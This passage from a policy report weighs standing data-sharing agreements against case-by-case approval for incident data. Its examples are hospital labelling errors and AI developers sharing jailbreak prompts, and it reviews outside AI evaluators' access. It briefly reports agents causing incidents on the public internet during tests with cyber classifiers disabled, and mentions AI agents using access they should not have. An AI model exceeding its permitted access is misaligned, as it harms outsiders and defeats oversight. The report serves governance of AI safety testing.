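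It is unclear whether the companies ever signed. Rai and Mint described the negotiations as continuing. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said it was uncertain whether the companies had concluded the deal before the Hugging Face attack. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but relies on another outlet's summary of the story. Neither company appears to have announced a signed contract by early December.

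The no-retention term would guard against distillation. It may also stop the model's owner from keeping the tester's prompts and training the model to pass the tests, though this is unclear from the reports. But a tester that deletes everything cannot prove a finding that the owner disputes, or easily check whether the next model has the same fault. A better term would let the tester keep its prompts, its scores and a short description of each failure. The owner would store the full transcripts for a fixed period and produce them in a dispute.

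A rival's warning also leaves written evidence that the company receiving it knew of a risk. Ehsan argues that this gives companies a reason to stay out of voluntary testing, because only those that take part end up with such evidence on record. A legal duty on all companies to take part would remove the advantage of staying out.

### Government institutes

Government testers have had earlier access than rivals. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to major new models before and after release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, reports that the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release in December 2024.

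In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Testing early versions is useful because the developer still has time to change the model. Like METR, the institutes have no competing product to sell.

Government testing can still go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved in incidents on the public internet during cybersecurity tests by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access to make conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also disabled the classifiers that detect requests for cyberattacks, so it could measure the models' underlying ability. Each choice makes sense for a realistic test, but together they put outsiders at risk. Anyone who approves a test with weakened safeguards should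 therefore approve the tester's network too, and specify who will watch the agents and who can stop them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

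OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows that a signed agreement can still leave much to case-by-case approval. The pilot, due to start in early December, gives Transluce six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides each time. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

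Other terms limit OpenAI's power. Transluce takes no payment. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

These terms are more open than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing, and one extract makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by that clause could not have explained why its report left something out, as Apollo Research and Transluce now can.

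| | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Contract discussed in 2026 | US and UK institutes | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Released | Commercially available | Some before release | A handful, at least one internal-only |
| Safeguards | Some external filters relaxed | Not reported | Cyber classifiers disabled in some UK tests | Not published |
| Developer's control | Saw results before publication | Not reported | Saw o1 findings before release | Decides on extra access; may request redactions |
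| Published result | Two reports | None known | Overview and technical report on o1 | Report to come, on released models only |

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, weeks after publicly promising evaluators independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

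### How approvals fail

Delay is the easiest failure to see. Novo Nordisk's *Received data access requests* says its review board plans to meet in March, June, September and December, so a request that just misses a meeting waits about three months for a decision. The applicant's own organisation can also cause delays. The researchers who waited for YODA's data also had to wait for their own legal department to confirm the agreements. A holder should publish the time from first enquiry to access, including time spent waiting for others, and count the applicants who give up.

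Case-by-case approval can give similar requests different answers. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com also takes enquiries about trials it does not list, and each company decides whether to make its own available. By September 2022, GSK had agreed for 71% of the studies researchers asked about, and Eisai for 9%. Some of the gap may come from the age of the trials or from what patients consented to, but a researcher's chances depended on which company had run the trial. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* also found little agreement among data providers on whether applicants need ethics approval. Reviewers can make decisions more consistent by publishing them with reasons and checking new requests against old ones.

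It is hard to prove that a data holder refused a request to protect its reputation, because the holder can usually give a respectable reason. Pfizer refused to give one dataset to the researchers reanalysing European drug trials, saying their approach had too little scientific merit. That may have been fair, but the company was judging a plan to check a trial whose data it had bought. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com rejected only two of 757 proposals because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk, but that count would not include any refusal that a company explained in another way.

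YODA reduces the suspicion by having someone other than the trial's owner decide, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data might make the company look bad. OpenAI can still withhold data to protect security or intellectual property, and Apollo may not be able to tell which reason is real. An outsider who could inspect the withheld material, such as a member of the board's safety committee, would make the promise easier to enforce.

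Developers can also influence a report without refusing anything. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But Reuters reports that they considered the risk that their report would deter developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it.

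The last failure does not appear in the figures for late and refused requests, because they count only requests that were made. Medical researchers can learn from registries and journals that a trial took place, which is how they knew to ask ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com about nearly 1,800 studies it did not list. AI incidents have no comparable public record. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes 80 incidents, and a rival could have asked only about those it had heard of. Corran could publish a register that gives the month of each incident, the type of failure and the kinds of records Corran holds. Other developers would then know what to apply for, and Corran could still refuse to release a working jailbreak.

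### The case for review

Most patients never hear about the individual studies that use their records, so somebody has to look after their interests. Before the Royal Free sent DeepMind 1.6 million records, a committee could have asked why DeepMind needed them. *How DARS engages with patients and the public* describes how NHS England involves patients and the public in the way it provides access to data, partly to build trust. If people lose that trust and opt out, the remaining records become less useful for finding faults like Ashby's.

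Critics can reply that review mostly delays honest researchers. The figures don't show whether they are right, because nobody knows what would have happened if the 91 proposals that failed at the panel had gone ahead. Even a low refusal rate would not show that review is useless, because applicants who expect scrutiny tend to ask for less data and protect it better.

The argument that case-by-case approval protects people is at least as strong for AI tests that weaken a model's safeguards. The people an escaped agent could harm are not parties to the contract, and a standing permission would let a tester combine risky settings that nobody had considered together. The argument that it supports public trust is weaker while developers choose their own evaluators and decide on those evaluators' requests. YODA publishes every request and the decision on it, according to Yale School of Public Health's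 *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. Transluce's plan to report what OpenAI declined is a step towards the same practice, but it relies on the evaluator to keep the record.

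## Choosing a form, or combining them

Ashby and Corran could avoid most of the delay of case-by-case review by signing a standing agreement, but they might spend years negotiating it. Whether the agreement is worth negotiating depends on how often they would use it, what could go wrong while others wait for a decision, and what a recipient could do with the data.

### The cost of signing once

An agreement to share data can take two years to negotiate even if it isn't legally binding. In April 2022 Australia's federal transport department, DITRDCA, circulated a draft agreement for sharing road crash data with the country's eight states and territories. All nine governments had signed by April 2024. The version history in DITRDCA's *Road Safety Data Sharing Agreement* (2024) lists six drafts. After 17 months the department was still changing the text to reflect legal advice, and the next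 draft replaced two planned committees with an existing working group.

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information sharing, and announced its members' agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. In Ghana, a phone company, a nonprofit and the statistics service took 13 months to agree terms for sharing data on people's movements. The Open Data Institute explains that the agreement was the first of its kind, and that the privacy regulator had asked for a formal contract instead of the non-binding agreement the parties had planned.

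Separate contracts can take just as long. *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers* describes a cancer study for which New York City's health department required agreements with its research partners and with 13 state cancer registries. The legal agreements took two years and seven and a half months from the start of funding, and they covered only that study.

Most of the time needed to set up a standing agreement goes into agreeing the text. Organisations can sign a finished agreement quickly. StrokeNet, a US network for stroke trials, has a central ethics board, and each hospital signs a "reliance agreement" to accept that board's review instead of repeating it. *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 25 regional centres, which had already commented on two drafts, signed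 in a median of 30 days, and the first 161 trial sites in a median of 27 days. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a single case with a similar pattern, in which the first institution took 11 months to get approval under a reliance arrangement and later ones took an average of one month.

A legislature can also influence how quickly organisations adopt an agreement. California passed a law requiring health and social care providers to sign one statewide agreement. According to EHRIntelligence, state officials finalised the framework in July 2022 after a year of consultation and set a signing deadline of 31 January 2023. CalMatters reported that most participants would then have until a year after publication to begin sharing.

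A group also has to allow time for renewal. StrokeNet replaced its agreements before some of them expired in July 2023, and sites took more than 100 days on average to approve the new terms. Linke and colleagues attribute the delay to out-of-date contact details and a lack of urgency, since the requests went out well before the deadline. No agreement lapsed. Ashby's group could avoid some of this delay by sending every contact a test message twice a year, which would also show whether an alert would reach them.

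StrokeNet moved most of its active sites to SMART IRB, a national reliance agreement that more than 1,300 institutions have joined. *The SMART IRB platform* explains that research hospitals wanted a national agreement because they had signed many regional and disease-specific master agreements, each with its own terms and legal review, and keeping track of them had become a burden. Ashby could have the same problem if it joined separate groups for transfusion, medical devices and its region, so it should ask each group to use common terms.

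### Evidence on time saved

The best measurements of what agreeing terms in advance can save come from contracts for clinical trials. A drug company and a research centre settle the legal terms once in a "master agreement", and each trial then needs only a short letter with its budget and protocol. The master agreement is therefore a framework agreement. The figures do not measure how fast an alert would travel between organisations.

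*Observational Study of Contracts Processing at 29 CTSA Sites* (Kiriakis, Gaich and colleagues, 2013) found that American research centres took an average of 55 days to settle a contract's terms and 103 days to have it fully signed. *Quantitative assessment of the impact of standard agreement templates* (Lawrence, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) found that the 55 days fell to 22 with a master agreement. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported that the 103 days fell to 73. A master agreement therefore saved about a month, but the full process still took more than two months.

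The University of California had similar results. In *Collaboration in Action*, Tran, Bowman-Carpio and colleagues (2017) compared 581 new contracts. The terms took 39 days to finalise with a master agreement and 73 without. The university had signed master agreements mainly with its busiest partners, which averaged six contracts each, compared with two for other companies. Some of the difference may therefore be because the people involved already knew each other.

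The time saved may not have helped many trials start sooner. In 86% of the contracts, negotiators had settled the terms by the day the last of the other approvals, such as ethics review and the budget, came through. A standing agreement would help Corran just as little if each alert still had to wait for approval from a manager who was on holiday.

Organisations that don't want to sign anything in advance can use a standard contract. Lawrence and colleagues studied two such contracts for clinical trials, which saved an average of 48 and 57 days respectively. The evidence for the first comes from organisations' own estimates, many from institutions that had helped write it. The savings they reported in an early survey ranged from seven days to six months.

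How that contract was drafted may be more useful to Corran than the averages. The drafters listed 28 terms, ranked them by difficulty and worked out what universities and companies each wanted from the hardest ones. They then started from the wording that earlier negotiations had usually settled on. Confidentiality, liability and ownership of data were among the hardest terms, as they would be for AI developers. Even so, *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure* reports that reaching consensus took two years.

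Much of the remaining delay has little to do with law. Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than ‘overlawyering’* describes a survey of 59 officials at US universities, who named administrators' workload and slow replies from researchers as the two biggest barriers. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* similarly found that a common agreement was necessary for shared ethics review but not enough to make it efficient.

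### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a standing agreement takes 400 hours of staff time to set up and two hours for each release, while a separate request takes 22 hours. The agreement saves 20 hours per release, so it breaks even after

400 / (22 − 2) = 20 releases.

The agreement's lifetime also matters. AISP's *Legal Frameworks for Cross-Sector Data Sharing* (2025) surveyed 37 American state and local data-sharing programmes and found that about half had a standard term for renegotiating, most often five years and sometimes three or one. If the parties had to start again at the end of each term, they would need four releases a year to break even over five years, about seven a year over three, and 20 over one. Borrowing another group's text might cut the set-up to 100 hours and the break-even point to five releases in total. If a separate request took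 only seven hours, the break-even point would instead rise to 80.

Staff time is only part of the cost. Suppose the material concerns a flaw that has a 0.5% chance each day of being exploited somewhere else, and that review adds 29 days. The chance of at least one exploitation in that time is

1 − 0.995²⁹ ≈ 13.5%.

A wait of 29 days is realistic. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*, which describes a service for dementia researchers, reports that the committees that control the data took a median of 28 days to decide, and a mean of 40.

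Speed also has a cost, because nobody checks each recipient's plans. Suppose the standing form adds a 2% chance that someone leaks or misuses a release. Let *H* be the harm if the flaw is exploited and *M* the loss if the material is misused. On these two terms, the standing form is better when

0.135 × *H* > 0.02 × *M*,

which means when *H* is more than about 15% of *M*. If a leak would cost £1 million, the standing form is better as long as exploitation would do more than about £150,000 of harm.

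| Change to the example | Chance of exploitation during review | Added chance of misuse | Standing form is better if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 2% | 15% of *M* |
| Review adds 11 weeks | 32% | 2% | 6% of *M* |
| Review adds three days | 1.5% | 2% | 134% of *M* |
| Daily chance of exploitation is 0.05% | 1.4% | 2% | 139% of *M* |
| Five recipients, each with a 2% chance of misuse | 13.5% | 9.6% | 71% of *M* |
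| Thirty recipients, each with a 2% chance | 13.5% | 45% | 336% of *M* |
| Material is nearly harmless, with a 0.1% chance of misuse | 13.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% of *M* |

Where the last column is above 100%, a standing permission is justified only if exploitation would be worse than misuse. This happens when review is quick, when the flaw is unlikely to be exploited, or when many people receive something dangerous. The row for thirty recipients assumes that the extra recipients don't need the material. If they have the same flaw, warning them prevents more harm, so *H* should also be larger.

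The example also assumes recipients can act on what they receive. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, points out that when an AI agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue. If a recipient can neither fix a problem nor watch for it, waiting for the data does it little harm.

The row for 11 weeks is based on a real delay during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers tried to let the safety boards of similar trials see each other's unpublished data. Dilts, Harrell and colleagues (2022) report in *Securely sharing DSMB reports to speed decision making* that one trial of plasma treatment agreed to join and handed over its study documents within nine weeks, but the contract for the data took 11 more. Meanwhile, the trial's safety board recommended that it stop enrolling because the treatment was very unlikely to show a benefit. That board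 did not see the combined data in time to use it in its decision. The board of a second trial saw the combined data before that trial finished enrolling. For two other trials, the agreement came so late that the researchers never combined the data. The paper does not report that the delays harmed a patient, but the project was meant to inform decisions during the trials, and it was too late to do that for three of the four.

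### What Ashby and Corran should choose

For alerts like Ashby's, a standing agreement breaks even well before 20 releases. Without one, Ashby would need a separate decision for each of the other 30 hospitals. If the first took 22 hours and the rest took five hours each, one alert would take 167 hours, compared with two under the agreement. The group would recover its 400 hours with the third alert. In practice, Ashby would probably telephone a few laboratories it knew instead of spending 167 hours on an alert, and the others would find out later.

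The alert also contains almost nothing that could be misused, so even a small chance of preventing harm justifies sending it under a standing permission. The investigation file is less urgent, because the fault is much less likely to hurt anyone once the other laboratories are checking labels by hand. If the checks cut the daily chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.05%, a 29-day review of the file carries a risk of only 1.4%, which is low enough for Ashby to make people apply for the staff interviews.

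Saving staff time isn't enough by itself to justify a standing agreement for Corran. Suppose lawyers at Corran and the other five companies spend a total of 2,000 hours on the contract. Without the agreement, deciding separately on five rivals takes 42 hours per jailbreak, again at 22 hours for the first and five for each of the rest. The agreement saves 40 of those hours, so the group would have to share 50 jailbreaks to recover its time. At four a year, that would take more than 12 years.

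Corran's case for a standing agreement depends on the harm from delay. Its rivals need the prompts themselves, which are dangerous to send. Exploitation and misuse would do roughly the same damage, since in both cases an attacker uses the jailbreak, so *H* is close to 100% of *M*. With five recipients the threshold is 71%, so the standing form is better. But if each rival had a 3% chance of leaking the prompts instead of 2%, the threshold would rise to 104% and separate decisions would be better. Corran should therefore strictly limit who at each company can open the prompts, and should be ready to return to separate decisions for any company whose security is poor.

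### A design with three tiers

Organisations can combine the two forms. More than two-thirds of the programmes in the AISP survey use layered agreements, typically with shared principles at the top, general terms for each organisation that supplies data, and a licence for each approved use. California's health agency, CHHS, works in a similar way. Its departments have had a shared agreement since 2016, but they must still file a proposal for each use of confidential data, according to CHHS (2018). CHHS's *Using Health and Human Services Data to Improve the Health and Well-Being* credits the 2016 agreement with letting departments share in "days and weeks and not months and years", though it gives no measurements.

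The Australian road agreement bases permission on who will use the data. The nine transport agencies can use the detailed crash database for agreed purposes without asking, while universities and other outsiders must apply. For incident data, it makes sense to base permission on the type of material as well.

| | Alerts and fixes | Narratives and working methods | Investigation files and raw records |
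|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Standing | Standing, with fewer recipients | Per request |
| At Ashby | Software version, trigger, manual check | Account of the error that does not identify the patient | Staff interviews, patient-level records |
| At Corran | Safeguard affected, severity, interim defence | How the red team found the jailbreak; the prompts | Full transcripts, analysis of why safeguards failed |
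| Recipients | All members, and outsiders at risk | Named transfusion managers or safeguard staff | Named people on the application |
| Who decides | Incident lead | Incident lead and a second trained person | Review panel |
| Deadline | Same day | Two working days | Ten working days |

The second person checks items in the middle column for details that don't belong there. If the narrative could identify Ashby's patient, it moves to the right-hand column unless the patient consents. Corran's second person looks for release dates and customers' data.

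Alerts should also reach organisations outside the group. In the summer of 2026 the White House announced a body through which AI developers and providers of essential services can share software vulnerabilities found by AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. American officials' concerns include flaws in the software that hospitals use. If Corran's model found the fault in Ashby's label software, a body like this might be the quickest way to tell hospitals.

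### Deadlines and renewed approval

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the panel misses it. In the Australian agreement, the working group aims to decide within 28 days. If a member objects, officials have another 28 days to reconcile the two sides, and if they fail, the request counts as rejected. One agency can therefore block a request by maintaining its objection. This is visible because the secretariat reports every year how many requests failed, which agency objected and why.

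Decisions about sharing incident data should go to someone more senior when a deadline is missed. In Duke University's *Industry Clinical Trial Agreement (CTA) process summary*, unresolved contract terms go to a director after 45 working days at the latest and to an executive director after 55, and staff should settle everything by day 60. Those periods are too long for a safety failure, but Ashby could use the same steps with shorter deadlines. Its panel would have ten working days, then the medical director would have five to decide and give reasons. Silence should never count as approval, because the patients in the records haven't agreed to anything.

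Standing permission should also lapse when the facts behind it change. The agreement should require a new decision in these cases:

- **A new purpose.** US officials estimate that model copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to the Hindustan Times. A group that signed up to prevent dangerous misuse should decide openly before it uses the same channel to detect copying, as the Forum's members do.
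- **A new recipient.** DITRDCA's agreement has a workable test. A contractor under an agency's control counts as its staff, but another department of the same government has to apply like any outsider.
- **A new kind of material.** Permission to send prompts does not cover the model's private reasoning.
- **A new combination.** Linking Ashby's narratives to hospital admissions could identify patients whom neither source would identify alone.
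- **A serious leak.** The member responsible goes back to separate decisions until it has fixed the cause.

Routine changes shouldn't require new approval. If Corran needed approval again whenever a rival hired a safeguard engineer, it would in effect have a per-request system.

### Emergency release

Sometimes ten working days is too long even for the most sensitive material. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, the chance of harm might be 10% a day instead of 0.5%. Over ten working days, or 14 calendar days, that comes to 77%. The Australian agreement has no clause for urgent release, which is reasonable for crash statistics but would be a serious gap for Ashby or Corran. A clause for them could work as follows:

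1. The incident lead confirms that someone faces serious harm before a normal decision could arrive, and that the recipient could use the material to prevent it.
2. A second person, from outside the team responsible for the failure, agrees by telephone. The organisation keeps someone on call for this.
3. They send the least material that will do the job, only to people who can act on it. Recipients delete it after 14 days unless the panel extends the period.
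4. The incident lead records the same day what went to whom, and why it couldn't wait.
5. The review panel examines the release within five working days. It can confirm it, cut the list of recipients or order them to delete the material at once.

The law still applies when the clause waives the group's own procedures, so Ashby needs a legal route for any patient data it sends. Its lawyers should write down in advance which routes would apply in an emergency. Reviewing a release afterwards cannot undo the disclosure of a jailbreak to a rival's engineers. It mainly helps correct the next decision, so the group has to rely mostly on the first two steps to prevent a bad release.

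### Will holders classify everything as sensitive?

A manager may be blamed if she puts an alert in the top tier and it embarrasses the hospital, but nobody will notice if she sends it to the panel instead. Lawyers can also discourage sharing. AISP found that lawyers who advise data-sharing programmes are often generalists, who may refuse requests because they have misunderstood the legal barriers. Corran's lawyers have better reasons for caution than most, because the FTC and several states are already demanding AI companies' documents.

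Tiers would make this worse if the holder classified whole incidents. Ashby could call the labelling error "sensitive" because its file contains staff interviews, and withhold the name of the software along with them. The agreement should instead require the holder to classify each piece of material separately, and to send an alert before restricting anything else about the incident. The manager would then have to justify leaving out the software version, which is hard to do.

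To check how members use the tiers, the hub would publish each year how much material every member placed in each one, and an outside reviewer would read a sample of restricted items. If Corran restricted nine items in ten and its rivals three in ten, the reviewer would start with Corran. The difference wouldn't prove that Corran restricts too much, because its incidents might be more dangerous.

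These measures can't stop a company from keeping an incident to itself. A strict audit might even encourage this, because auditors can't sample an incident that was never entered in the system. The objection is strongest for narratives, because they take judgement to classify and lawyers will often want to withhold them. It is weaker for alerts, where the company reveals little and the group can agree a short list of required facts.

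### Will emergency release become routine?

An emergency route will probably attract ordinary requests if the normal route is slow. StrokeNet's sites took more than 100 days over a renewal that nobody thought urgent, so people who want a quick answer have a reason to call their request an emergency. Giving some requests priority can also delay others. Lawrence and colleagues describe four COVID-19 studies whose contracts took between 16 and 75 days on average, compared with 103 in the earlier figures, but some of the speed came from putting other studies on hold. A review panel that spends its week on emergency releases will fall behind on ordinary applications, and more applicants will then try the emergency route.

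Counting the releases helps break this cycle. After the third emergency release of the same kind of material in a year, the group should have to decide whether to bring that material under standing permission or speed up the panel. If Ashby's group has three emergencies in which a hospital needed the printer logs to find out whether its own machine was affected, it should add those logs, without patients' details, to the middle tier. If Corran's emergencies all involve full transcripts, the better remedy is a panel that can meet within a day, because a standing permission for transcripts would expose too much.

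The panel can also become a formality. If it confirms 20 emergency releases in a row, the incident leads may have excellent judgement, or the panel may have stopped checking the releases carefully. An outsider could review a few of the records to find out which. The group should suspend a member's emergency powers if it repeatedly sends material that could have waited, but it should not punish an incident lead for one honest mistake. A lead who is punished for one will wait for the panel next time, even if attackers are already using the jailbreak.
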